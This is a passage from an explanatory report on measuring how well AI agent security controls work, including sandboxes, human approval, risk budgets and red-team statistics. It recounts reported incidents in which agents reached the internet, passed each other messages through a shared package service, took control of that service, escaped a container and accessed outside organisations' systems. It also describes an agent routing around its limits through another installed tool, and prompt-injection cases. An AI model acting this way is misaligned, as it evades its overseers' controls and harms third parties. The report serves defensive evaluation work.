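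Putting everything into rules also has a drawback: it can get in the way of legitimate work. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, the larger set of rules interrupted 4.2% of safe actions, compared with 2.1% for the simpler system, and the share of completed tasks fell from 90.7% to 86.9%. A score could therefore still be useful, at least for choosing between actions that are all acceptable to the company.

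### Many small risks, or one large one

The ceiling applies to each action separately. Ten emails with a risk of 1.30 each would all pass a ceiling of 2, although their combined risk is 13. Tripathi and colleagues subtract each action's risk when they compare possible plans, and they limit the total cost of a run, but they set no limit on its total risk.

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a malicious log entry that repeatedly causes an agent to restart a service. The agent has permission for each restart, but the restarts together keep the service offline. The paper proposes tracking risk across the whole task, an approach it traces to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government.

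RATION blocks any action that breaks an explicit limit in the user's request, such as a named email recipient. It also counts tool calls, actions that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. For each count, it sets a threshold that 95% of earlier harmless runs of similar tasks stayed below. When the agent crosses a threshold, the system holds the action, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half, rather than blocking the agent. On one demanding set of tests, the rules and thresholds together reduced the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%.

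Counting actions avoids guessing how effective each control is, but prompting the agent to reconsider offers little protection if an attacker has thoroughly misled it. The agent could propose the same action again and pass under the raised threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that a company could ask the user to confirm the action instead.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter limit by using a single risk budget for the whole task. Each risky step leaves less of the budget for later steps. With a budget of 5 points, the invoice agent could send three emails at 1.30 points each, but not a fourth.

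They also share Soo Hoo's objection to averages, which applies to a risk ceiling too. A ceiling of 2 on average loss would allow a 1% chance of losing 150 points (an average of 1.5) and rule out a 50% chance of losing 5 (an average of 2.5), though the company might much prefer the second. Pan and colleagues sample possible outcomes of the next step, give the worst ones more weight, and compare the result with the remaining budget.

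In tests on Llama 3 70B, an older open model, the success rate of indirect prompt injection fell from 45.5% to about 14%. Attacks placed directly in the user's request still succeeded 43.5% of the time, down from 87.75%. The method also depends on automated estimates of the harm each step might do, which a company that adopted it would still have to check.

### Is approval counted twice?

At High, approval is both a hard rule and a factor in the formula. The rule ensures that no email leaves without a recorded approval, while the factor is an estimate of how many harmful emails the clerk approves anyway, so including both isn't in itself double counting.

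Song describes two automatic tests of human approval. One confirms that the runtime stops before an action has any effect, and the other confirms that it continues correctly after a simulated approval or rejection. A system could pass both tests with a clerk who approves everything, in which case the rule would work perfectly but approval's effectiveness would be zero.

The company does double count if it uses the credit for approval as a reason to skip approval. The email's risk is 1.30 with approval included, which looks low enough to send without asking anyone, but 4.32 without it. A runtime that uses the score to decide whether to ask a clerk should therefore leave approval out of that calculation. It can then recalculate the risk with approval included. If the result is still too high, as 2.59 would be, the runtime can refuse the email without asking the clerk.

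A likelihood taken from past incidents can also count the effect of approval twice, as it can with a sandbox. If approval was the only control in force at the time and the company counted only the harmful emails that were sent, the likelihood would be 0.03 instead of 0.10, and the risk at High would be 0.39 instead of 1.30. The company should therefore also count the harmful emails that the clerk refused.

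## How is a control's effectiveness measured?

A rating of 0.70 for human approval kept the agent's email under the ceiling at High, and a rating of 0.40 would have put it over. Both numbers are invented. To get a real one, the company has to find out how often attacks succeed with a control in force and how often the same attacks succeed without it:

ε = 1 − (success rate with the control ÷ success rate without it)

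Suppose testers write 100 malicious invoices to test the sandbox. With the sandbox off, 60 of them lead the agent to run a script that does damage, compared with 12 when it is on. Dividing 0.12 by 0.60 gives a bypass probability of 0.20, so the sandbox's effectiveness, ε, is 0.80. Medical researchers calculate vaccine efficacy the same way, from the infection rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

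The test without the sandbox matters because 40 of the 100 attacks failed on their own. The agent may have ignored the instruction, or the script may have crashed. Testers who ran the invoices only with the sandbox on would see 88 attacks fail and might rate the sandbox at 0.88, which would put the residual exposure at 0.12 instead of 0.20. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) addresses the same problem for guardrails, which are filters that screen what a model reads or writes. A model can refuse a harmful request without a guardrail, and the percentages in the title are three different values for the guardrail's own share of the refusals.

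The rating can also be negative. According to *ASPI* (2026), agents become more vulnerable to prompt injection when they ask for clarification of an ambiguous request, even though asking seems cautious. The formula for residual exposure accepts only ratings from 0 to 1, so a company that measured −0.10 and entered 0 would be treating a harmful control as if it had no effect.

### How much 100 attacks can show

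With 100 attacks in each condition, the 95% interval for the sandbox's rating runs from about 0.65 to 0.89. The interval is usually calculated from the logarithm of the bypass probability, whose standard error here is √(1/12 − 1/100 + 1/60 − 1/100), or about 0.28. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives bypass probabilities from 0.11 to 0.35, so the sandbox would let through about three times as many attacks at the high end as at the low end.

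That calculation treats the two sets of attacks as unrelated. If testers run the same attacks with and without the control, they can see which outcomes changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses McNemar's test, which is based only on those changes, and notes that it is more powerful than comparing two independent proportions.

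Pairing helps most with weak controls. Suppose a control reduces successful attacks from 60 to 48, for a rating of 0.20. If the tests with and without the control use unrelated batches of attacks, the interval is about −0.04 to 0.38, so the control might do nothing. If they use the same attacks, and the control stopped 12 and let in no new ones, the interval narrows to about 0.09 to 0.30. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 12 would go the same way only about once in 2,000 tests. For the sandbox, pairing improves the interval only slightly, to 0.67 to 0.88 at best.

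Counting attacks can also overstate how much evidence there is. Testers often write a few malicious invoices and then vary the wording. If the 100 attacks are 20 invoices in five versions each, and the five versions of an invoice always succeed or fail together, the company has only 20 independent results and the interval widens to about 0.31 to 0.94. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which bases several attacks on each of 90 cases, handles this by resampling whole cases. The analysis draws 90 cases at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and always keeps the attacks from one case together. Each draw uses the same cases with and without a defence, so the comparison stays paired.

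Comparing many products also makes it more likely that a chance difference will look significant. The guardrail evaluation covered 10 models, which makes 45 possible pairs, so it lowered the threshold for a significant difference from 0.05 to 0.0011. A company that tests ten sandboxes and buys the one with the best score should expect it to do somewhat worse in use, because the best score probably includes some luck.

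### Conditions for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, which means specifying the attacker's goals and resources and what counts as success. Second, the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The paper illustrates a failure of the first condition with a drug trial that reports three-year survival for the old treatment and two-year survival for the new one. Running more attacks does not fix this kind of mismatch. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests, but the conditions apply equally to comparing an agent with and without a sandbox.

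A control's rating depends on how many tries testers allow, and this number is easy to get wrong. Suppose every malicious invoice has a 12% chance of succeeding on each try with the sandbox on and a 60% chance with it off, and the tries are independent. With one try in each condition, the rating is 0.80. If testers allow five tries with the sandbox on but only one with it off, 47% of the invoices succeed at least once with it on, and the rating falls to 0.21. With five tries in both conditions, 99% succeed without the sandbox, and the rating is 0.52. Even when both conditions allow the same number of tries, the rating is of little use to a company that doesn't know that number.

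Repeated tries might not raise the success rate. If the same 12 invoices always get past the sandbox and the other 88 never do, five tries give the same result as one. Testers need to run each attack several times to find out whether its result varies between tries. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for 100 harmful prompts. Changing the model's randomness setting barely affected the average success rate, except at the highest settings, but it greatly changed how success rates varied from prompt to prompt.

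*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using agents, recommends running a fixed number of trials for each kind of attack and resetting the agent's state between trials. Without a reset, if one malicious invoice leaves a false note in the agent's memory, the next may succeed because of that note, and the testers will blame the wrong control.

Measuring effectiveness also requires a judge, Chouldechova and colleagues' term for whatever decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a text search or another language model. If it misses a tenth of the successes in both conditions, the rating doesn't change, because the error cancels when one rate is divided by the other. But false alarms don't cancel this way. If the judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, the sandbox's rating falls from 0.80 to 0.74, and even a perfect control would score only about 0.92.

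Some false alarms come from behaviour unrelated to the attack. For example, the invoice agent sometimes emails suppliers anyway. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of software that detects prompt injection, corrects for this by measuring how often the model shows the same behaviour after reading harmless documents and subtracting that rate. A detector's miss rate is not a bypass probability, because an attack that the detector misses may still fail, so the study also runs the attacks on live models.

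A control that blocks every email has an effectiveness of 1 against harmful emails but makes the agent useless. Testers should therefore also report how much legitimate work the agent still completes. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) measures this in runs without attacks. Du and colleagues measure it in runs with and without attacks, which also identifies agents that resist an injection but abandon the user's task.

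### Ratings close to 1

If the company rates a control at 0.99 and its true effectiveness is 0.95, the real residual exposure is 0.05, five times the estimated 0.01.

A test with 100 attacks is too small to reliably distinguish a control rated 0.99 from one rated 0.95. If 60 of the attacks succeed without any control, the stronger control should let through 0.6 attacks on average and the weaker one 3. But the weaker control will let through one or none in about a fifth of such tests, so a company could easily mistake it for the stronger one.

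A test with no successful attacks does not show that the true success rate is zero. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), two kinds of attack had no successes in 144 tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, but the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate still extends to 2.6%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* also uses the Wilson interval, because the standard approximation is unreliable near 0 and 100%.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the attacks succeed without the control. If 60% of them do, a success rate of at most 2.6% with the control means its effectiveness is at least 0.96. If only 3% do, its effectiveness could be as low as 0.13. To support a rating of 0.99 against attacks that succeed 60% of the time without the control, the company would need to run about 640 attacks with no successes.

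If no attacks succeed in either condition, the formula divides zero by zero. This happened with one of the attacks in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 100 prompts under both conditions. Du and colleagues chose models that could do the ordinary tasks but were still vulnerable to some attacks. A defence's effect can be measured on such models, but its rating may not apply to a more resistant model, because the few attacks that still succeed against that model may also be the hardest to block.

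### Attackers who adapt

Testing a control against a fixed set of attacks measures its average performance over that set. But an attacker who learns which 12 of the 100 invoices beat the sandbox will send only those, and the sandbox may then stop almost none of them. In *Learning to Inject*, fixed attacks did significantly worse than attacks optimised for the purpose.

Red teams help because a skilled tester adapts each attack after seeing how the last one failed. Shaffer and Voicu compare this kind of testing with attack-simulation software, which continuously runs a broad library of scripted techniques. The software can detect a control that has weakened after a settings change. Penetration tests are less frequent and narrower in scope, but testers can try new combinations. Shaffer and Voicu treat the effectiveness measured in simulation as an upper bound, because the library contains only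 known techniques.

A red team's findings are harder to turn into a rate. If a tester gets a fraudulent email past the clerk after three weeks, the success rate could be one in one or one in several hundred, depending on what counts as an attempt. The company could instead fix the effort, for example by giving equally skilled teams five days on each task, and record the share of tasks in which they succeed at least once. *SoK* suggests a similar measure, which counts an attack as successful if any of several runs succeeds.

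The teams need as much freedom to adapt when the control is off as when it is on. Otherwise the company's comparison would reflect differences in the attackers' skill as well as the effect of the control.

### Counting incidents before and after

A company that already uses its agent may have incident records. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes a simple estimate for financial firms:

κ = 1 − (incidents after the control ÷ incidents before it)

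Dixon's κ (kappa) plays the same role as ε. If human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, the estimate is 0.80. This method is attractive because it uses real incidents instead of staged attacks, but the two years compared may differ in ways other than human approval.

The amount of work might also have changed. If the agent took 50,000 actions in the first year and 25,000 in the second, because waiting for a clerk slowed it down, then incidents per 1,000 actions fell from 2 to 0.8, which gives a rating of 0.60. Companies also tend to add controls after a bad year, when incidents might have fallen anyway. If a normal year has 60 incidents, the rating should be 1 − 20/60, or 0.67.

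The estimate is also imprecise when there are few incidents. A fall from five incidents to one also gives 0.80, but the 95% interval runs from well below zero to about 0.98. If the company introduced a sandbox in the same month as approval, their effects can't be separated using the incident records. Dixon uses κ for a whole set of controls, so entering it as the rating of one of them would credit that control with the others' effects.

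The company could get a better comparison by first requiring approval for a randomly chosen half of its suppliers and comparing the two halves over the same months. This would be slow, and emails from the other half would go unchecked in the meantime. For an agent that can redirect payments, staged attacks seem a more sensible test.

### Starting from expert judgment

Before a company has any test results or incidents to learn from, it can only estimate a control's effectiveness from expert opinion. In Shaffer and Voicu's method, each expert gives a median estimate of the effectiveness, an upper value that the expert is 90% sure it doesn't exceed, and a rating of their own expertise. The method then fits a Beta distribution to each expert's median and upper value. This distribution is a probability curve over the range from 0 to 1, and its two parameters, α and β, determine where it peaks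 and how wide it is.

Shaffer and Voicu then average the curves instead of the estimates. If one expert says 0.90 and another says 0.30, the combined curve has two humps, which show that the experts disagree. A single figure of 0.60 would hide this. They calculate the mean and median of the combined curve, first with equal weights and then weighted by self-rated expertise, and use the lowest of the four results. They admit that doing arithmetic on these ratings isn't valid and call it a practical compromise.

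Even the lowest of the four averages may overstate a control's effectiveness. If the expert who said 0.30 is right, the residual exposure is 0.70, while a company using 0.60 would expect 0.40. The survey also asks only for an upper value, so the lower end of each expert's range comes from the shape of the fitted curve. A company should worry about the lower end, where the control is least effective, and a question about it would be easy to add.

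Test results can then update the estimate. In the standard method, the Beta-binomial update, attacks that the control stopped count towards α and attacks that got through count towards β:

Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + stopped, β + got through)

The mean of a Beta(α, β) distribution is α ÷ (α + β). Suppose the experts' view of the sandbox is Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.70. The company then tries 40 scripts that it knows do damage without the sandbox, and the sandbox stops 36. The new distribution is Beta(43, 7), with a mean of 0.86 and a 95% range of about 0.75 to 0.94. The 40 tests outweighed the experts' opinion, which counted as much as ten test results. If the company had included scripts that fail even without the sandbox, it would have credited the sandbox with stopping those too.

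A company with no opinion can start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Shaffer and Voicu use this as their default.

### What logs leave out

The same update can also be applied to a control's own logs, which are cheaper and far more plentiful than tests. But Shaffer and Voicu warn that a log contains only what the control detected. In their example, a control detects 70% of attempts and misses the rest. Its estimated effectiveness will rise towards 1, although the true value is 0.70.

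Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts. The control detects and stops 700, and the other 300 get through without leaving a record. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, the company updates to Beta(701, 1), which has a mean of about 0.999. It would estimate the residual exposure at about 0.0014 when it is really 0.30. Collecting more logs makes this worse, because the company becomes more confident in the wrong value.

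Shaffer and Voicu propose anchoring the estimate to expert opinion, since experts know something about what the control can't detect. But a large number of logged successes can still outweigh that opinion. If the experts' opinion is expressed as Beta(14, 6), which has a mean of 0.70 and the weight of 20 observations, the 700 logged successes raise the mean to 0.99. Keeping it at 0.75 would require giving their opinion the weight of 3,500 observations. The company would do better to give the logs very little weight.

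Staged attacks avoid the problem because the testers know how many they sent. If they send 100 and the control records 70, they know to look for the other 30. Shaffer and Voicu recommend simulations, red teams and penetration tests for this reason.

Approval records for the invoice agent have the same gap. They list the emails a clerk refused, but a fraudulent email the clerk approved looks like any other approved email until a supplier complains. The company could add a few fraudulent test drafts to the queue and count how many the clerk refuses.

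### What Tripathi and colleagues measured

Tripathi and colleagues tested their runtime, but their paper gives no value of ε for any control, in either the main text or the appendix. They tested it on 612 runs containing 1,936 events, of which they labelled 842 unsafe. The runtime intervened on 798 of the unsafe events, or 94.8%. It denied 619, sent 121 for human approval, and redirected 58 that were using up the budget without saving any work.

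Three of the paper's nine attack scenarios are close to the invoice agent's threats. The table shows Wilson intervals calculated from the paper's counts.

| Scenario | Interventions | Rate | 95% interval | Main reason for the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to escape the sandbox or reach the network | 34 of 43 | 79.1% | 65–89% | Incomplete classification of commands |
| Writing a poisoned memory | 79 of 86 | 91.9% | 84–96% | Harmful meaning that an exact filter missed |
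| External action without approval | 121 of 128 | 94.5% | 89–97% | No label marking the action as risky |

Tripathi and colleagues count anything other than immediate, unrestricted permission as an intervention, so their figures of 0.79, 0.92 and 0.95 are not reliable measures of the effectiveness of sandboxing, memory scoping and human approval. A request for approval counts even if the clerk then approves the harmful action. If clerks refused 70% of the 121 actions sent to them, the runtime would have stopped about 90% of the unsafe events, and if they approved everything, it would have stopped 80%. The paper's sample code counts only denials, which would give 73.5%.

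The rates also apply to the whole runtime, with every rule active. The 79 poisoned memories may have failed because of limits on who can write notes, a filter on the text or some other check. To measure the effect of memory scoping alone, the testers would have had to repeat the same attacks with only memory scoping removed.

Tripathi and colleagues also didn't test an agent with no controls. Their simpler comparison system, based on roles and permitted tools, intervened on 565 of the 842 unsafe events and missed 277, while the full runtime missed 44. Applying the formula to those misses gives 1 − 44/277, or about 0.84. That is a fair summary of the additional rules' combined improvement over the simpler system. It can't be split between the rules, and they don't give the simpler system's results for each scenario.

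"Unsafe" here means that the action broke at least one of the company's policies, so an email sent without approval is unsafe even if its contents are harmless. The sandbox figure is especially easy to misread because it covers only attempts to break out, but a sandbox also reduces the damage from scripts that stay inside. Tripathi and colleagues call for repeated runs, uncertainty intervals and independently built tests.

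### Likelihood learned with the controls running

Tripathi and colleagues do give a formula for learning from experience, but it updates the likelihood of a threat and not the effectiveness of a control:

Likelihood = (α + events) ÷ (α + β + trials)

This is the mean of the same Beta-binomial update, with α and β describing the company's initial view. If "events" means only the attacks that succeeded despite the controls, the calculation again counts the controls twice. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices from unknown senders with its sandbox and script reviewer in force, and 10 malicious scripts do damage. Ignoring the initial view, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.01. Multiplying that by the residual exposure of 0.10 would give 0.001, a tenth of the damage rate the company observed.

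The company's records show the rate that remains under its current controls, 0.01, provided that it noticed all the damage. It needs ε only to predict the effect of changing those controls. For example, if the reviewer stops half of the malicious scripts, removing the reviewer should double the rate to 0.02.

Red-team results are much better suited to estimating a control's effectiveness than to updating the likelihood of an attack, because a red team attacks on purpose. If 60 of 100 staged malicious invoices succeed, the company learns how vulnerable its agent is to such invoices, but not what share of the invoices arriving by email are malicious.

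### The charge of false precision

Given these difficulties, an effectiveness of 0.80 may be more precise than the evidence supports. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, combines evidence from many experiments on hidden instructions in agents but doesn't assume that a success probability from one experiment holds in another. He records what each source supports and avoids a "quantitative meta-analysis from incomparable studies". Dixon similarly keeps some of his method's settings fixed, partly to avoid "false precision" before there is enough data to estimate them.

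Shaffer and Voicu answer this kind of objection with an argument from Hubbard and Seiersen's book on measuring cybersecurity risk, which defines a measurement as any observation that reduces uncertainty. By that definition, an expert's estimate of "probably between 0.65 and 0.89" is a measurement if the expert is calibrated, meaning that their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. A company that refuses to rate its sandbox still has to decide whether to let the agent run scripts, and it will rely on an unstated estimate of how well the sandbox works.

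The reply is convincing for ranges from people whose earlier estimates have been checked against results, but it doesn't justify a single figure such as 0.80 from someone with no such record. Ranges are easily lost, because the formula for residual exposure takes one number for each control. Shaffer and Voicu also reduce their distributions to single values in the current version of their model. They tested the effect with 1,000 random draws for five controls. The five most useful security fixes stayed the same as long as each rating rested on the equivalent of at least 20 observations. The order changed only among middling fixes with similar benefits. Single numbers may therefore be good enough for deciding what to fix first, at least in that model.

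Labelling the source of each number would also help. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) labels important claims as guaranteed by the design, argued by reasoning, set as a target or measured. He labels his ratings of countermeasures as argued by reasoning and states that none of the book's values is a measurement.

The invoice company can check whether the uncertainty matters by running its calculation at both ends of the range. With the sandbox's effectiveness against malicious scripts at 0.80, the total residual risk was 2.16 points per invoice. At 0.89 it would be about 1.93, and at 0.65 about 2.53. Harmful external actions are the largest remaining risk in every case, so the company can start work on its emails without testing the sandbox further. But if its limit were 2 points per invoice, the total would be within the limit at 0.89 and over it at 0.65, so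 100 test attacks wouldn't be enough to show whether the sandbox is adequate.

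## How much does sandboxing reduce exposure?

The invoice company rated its sandbox at 0.80 against malicious scripts, 0.20 against harmful external actions and 0 against memory poisoning. The evidence for such ratings comes from a few small experiments and from incidents in 2026 in which agents at two AI laboratories reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. This evidence supports a high rating under some conditions and zero under others.

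### What a sandbox restricts

A script normally runs with all the rights of the account that started it. On the accounts server, the invoice agent's script could read every file open to that account, start other programs, connect to any address and use any password it found. A sandbox restricts each of these. The script can read only the files it needs, and it has either no network connection or access to only a short list of addresses. Any program it starts runs under the same limits. *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also includes limits on processor time, memory and storage, which keep a runaway script from bringing down the machine.

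Credentials need separate protection, because a stolen password can be used from anywhere, even after the sandbox closes. The safest arrangement is to keep passwords out of the sandbox and have software outside it log in for the script running inside.

Sandboxes also differ in what separates the script from the rest of the machine. Much depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files and hardware.

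| Kind of sandbox | What the script gets | What it must defeat to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The ordinary system, minus the files and connections that the kernel refuses | The kernel's checks, or a gap in the rules |
| Container | Its own file system and its own view of running programs, on the host's kernel | The shared kernel, the container software, or a careless setting |
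| Virtual machine | A simulated computer with its own kernel | The hypervisor, the software that keeps simulated computers apart |

Developers often choose containers over virtual machines because containers usually use less memory and start faster. Britain's NCSC does not consider a standard container a strong security boundary on its own, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026). The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges the program doesn't need.

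How much protection a container gives a company depends on how it is set up. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, the container discarded all file changes at the end of each session, so none could reach the host. This follows from the design, so there is no need to measure a rate. But *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports a platform whose container kept data between sessions and did not limit outbound connections.

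### Harm without an escape

A malicious script can do damage from inside a sandbox, even one that works perfectly. The invoice agent's script has to report whether each invoice matches its purchase order, so a malicious one could report that a fraudulent invoice matches, and the company would then pay the fraudster through its normal process. If the sandbox lets the script edit the purchase orders, it could change those too.

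Any service the agent may use is another route for data to leave the sandbox, as with the email tool. If the script can reach a supplier's website to check prices, it can probably also send data there. He et al. describe a tool whose instructions tell the agent to send an extra copy of a backup to an attacker. The agent has permission to read and transfer the files, so a sandbox that allows both actions would not block the extra copy.

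The company's rating of 0.20 against harmful external actions is therefore a guess about how much of the harm passes through routes the sandbox can block. It would be right if a fifth of the harm came from scripts contacting the outside world directly and the sandbox stopped all of them. In that case, a stronger sandbox would leave the rating at 0.20, but restricting the email tool to approved recipients could reduce the remaining harm a lot.

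### An early test with and without a container

In 2024, He et al. ran one of the first comparisons. They built an agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, to turn requests into system commands, and gave it 95 malicious tasks, of which 25 threatened confidentiality, 35 integrity and 35 availability.

Without a sandbox, the agent accepted 90 of the 95 tasks, and 76 of its attacks succeeded, or 80% of all 95 tasks. The success rate was 96% for attacks on confidentiality, 86% for integrity and 63% for availability. When the same agent ran in a Docker container with settings that He et al. call appropriate, none of its attacks succeeded.

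The container's estimated effectiveness is 1 − 0/0.80 = 1. If it was tested on all 95 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate with the container has an upper limit of 3.9%. That limit implies an effectiveness of at least about 0.95, if the 80% is treated as exact.

This perfect score is a good result, but He and colleagues assume that the server is secure and that the agent's programs have no exploitable memory errors, which rules out some of the main ways an attacker could escape the container. They also don't describe the container's settings or report how much legitimate work the agent could still do in it. If they adjusted the settings after seeing which attacks got through, the score shows that suitable settings exist, but a company choosing its settings in advance could do worse.

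### The harness experiment

In a more recent experiment, *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tested sandboxing and three other controls on current commercial agents. Gore wanted to know whether ready-made controls work on coding agents and whether a company can distribute those controls to its developers inside the harness, meaning all the software around the model.

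He tested Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5, first as installed and then with the controls added. Both agents could take any action without asking. He then tested Pi, an open-source harness, and SHarD, his own version of Pi, which installs with a single command and has three of the controls built in.

The sandbox was nono, which on a Mac uses restrictions built into the operating system. Once a session starts, the agent can't lift them, and every program it launches inherits them. Skill scanning sends skills, which are add-on packages of instructions, to an outside service that checks them for malicious content before the agent installs them. Tool restriction blocks the commands for deleting files. Content protection tries to filter out malicious text before the model reads it.

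Gore wrote 23 tests and scored each one 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a mixed result and 0 for a failure. A result was mixed if, for example, a malicious instruction reached the model but the agent ignored it. Each score below is the average of these test scores as a percentage, leaving out inconclusive tests.

| Control and number of tests | Claude Code, before and after | Codex, before and after | Pi, then SHarD |
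|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing (6) | 58.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 83.3% | 66.7%, 100% |
| Skill scanning (6) | 58.3%, 100% | 16.7%, 75.0% | 58.3%, 100% |
| Tool restriction (2) | 50.0%, 100% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 50.0%, 100% |
| Content protection (9) | 66.7%, 66.7% | 61.1%, 61.1% | 37.5%, 44.4% (no control added) |
| All tests (23) | 60.9%, 87.0% | 45.7%, 69.6% | 52.3%, 78.3% |

Two of the six sandbox tests check that permitted actions still work, so the 100% for sandboxing can't be read as an effectiveness of 1. One of these tests requires the agent to reach an approved website, and the other requires it to create and edit a file in a permitted folder. An agent with no sandbox should pass both and score 33%. The other four tests check whether the agent can reach an unapproved website, edit files in a forbidden folder, or change a system setting in either of two ways.

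If Claude Code passed the two permitted-action tests both times, its score on the other four rose from 1.5 to 4. That is encouraging, but even with no failures in four tests, the Wilson interval for the failure rate extends to 49%. Gore designed the tests to show whether a control works at all, and they do that well, but they can't distinguish a sandbox rated 0.80 from one rated 0.99.

Codex scored lower because Gore tested it without the sandbox's network filter. That filter conflicted with Codex's own, and he couldn't get both to run. One failed test out of six would give Codex's score of 83.3%, which fits a sandbox that protected the files but not the network. Claude Code lost its connection until Gore added the addresses of an outside monitoring company to the approved list. Each address an agent needs to function is one more place a malicious script could send data.

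### When a good baseline hides a control

Content protection didn't change either commercial agent's score. One reason, according to Gore, is that the models were already moderately good at spotting prompt injection, which left less room for improvement.

The difference between scores with and without a control depends on the baseline as well as on the control's effectiveness. A control that stops half of the remaining failures has an effectiveness of 0.50, but it raises a baseline score of 16.7% by about 42 points and one of 66.7% by only about 17. Dividing the failure rate with the control by the rate without it removes this dependence on the baseline, although the estimate still becomes less precise as the number of failures shrinks.

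The good baseline can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code still lost a third of the available points and the control recovered none of them. Gore's other reason, that the control triggered on only one of the nine tests aimed at it, seems more important. The control also wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack and broke the scanning process, so he switched it off outside its own tests and left it out of SHarD.

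Pi's content score rose by about 7 points even though it had no content protection. In one test, the agent happened to look through its skills, found the scanner and became more suspicious. It didn't do this again in similar tests. With so few tests, chance can produce a difference of that size, including in the other rows.

The most useful finding for sandboxing may be one Gore hadn't planned. He asked the default version of Pi to install a malicious tool server, which Pi can't do. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that limited Pi to its own folders would have prevented this.

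### Containers with a known weakness

Unlike these tests, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* set capable agents the task of breaking out. It found that leading models can escape a container if it has weaknesses that plausibly occur in real systems. Some of the weaknesses were settings that gave the container too much access, which careful configuration can fix. Others were published flaws in the kernel or the container software, which the owner can fix by installing updates.

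The result applies only to containers that have such a weakness, so a company also needs to know what share of its own containers have one. Suppose one in ten does, and an agent that tries to escape from a weak container succeeds half the time. The overall escape rate is then 0.10 × 0.50, or 5% of attempts. Keeping containers up to date might cut this to almost nothing, while a mistake in a shared template that put a weakness in every container would raise it to 50%. Tripathi and colleagues' result of 34 interventions in 43 attempts doesn't show how much sandboxing alone reduces exposure either, because it reflects their whole set of rules.

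### Design, configuration and coverage

How well a sandbox works in practice depends on its design, configuration and coverage. Its design determines what it would stop if everyone set it up as intended. Its configuration is how they actually set it up, and its coverage is the share of harmful routes that pass through it. The 2026 incidents involved failures of all three.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a configuration failure. The company asked Claude models to find hidden information in simulated networks and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. In six runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. They did so without breaking out of anything, because the network restriction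 everyone was relying on was missing. Its effectiveness in those runs was therefore zero, however good the design.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

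In its technical report, OpenAI says each test ran in its own container, behind a separate network boundary. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that stored packages. In May 2026, agents in training runs began using this service to leave messages for one another. They used a login that OpenAI had given them and didn't exploit any flaw. They could exchange messages despite running in separate containers because every container could read from and write to the service.

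By the end of May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. In June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI then shut the service down and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw in the service and reached the internet again.

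On 9 July, an agent escaped its container, took control of the surrounding virtual machine and tried to connect to the internet directly. The network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service, which the controls allowed. A test of direct connections alone would have found no weakness in the network boundary.

OpenAI then required a small virtual machine for every workload, initially blocked all outbound connections, and removed the package service from that environment. The virtual machines strengthen the design, and the other two changes improve coverage by closing the route the agents had used.

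Outsiders checked part of this account for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026) reported in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved between 7 and 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen. METR said that OpenAI's redactions left out nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

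The invoice company can estimate its sandbox's effectiveness by multiplying three fractions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of harmful attempts use a route the sandbox covers, that the sandbox is correctly configured in 98% of runs, and that it then stops 99% of attempts on the covered routes. Its effectiveness is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.92. The residual exposure is therefore about 0.08, roughly eight times the 0.01 it would be if the sandbox covered every route and were always configured correctly. An attacker who knows about the uncovered route will use it every time, so the sandbox's effectiveness against that attacker is zero.

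### Why incidents give no effectiveness value

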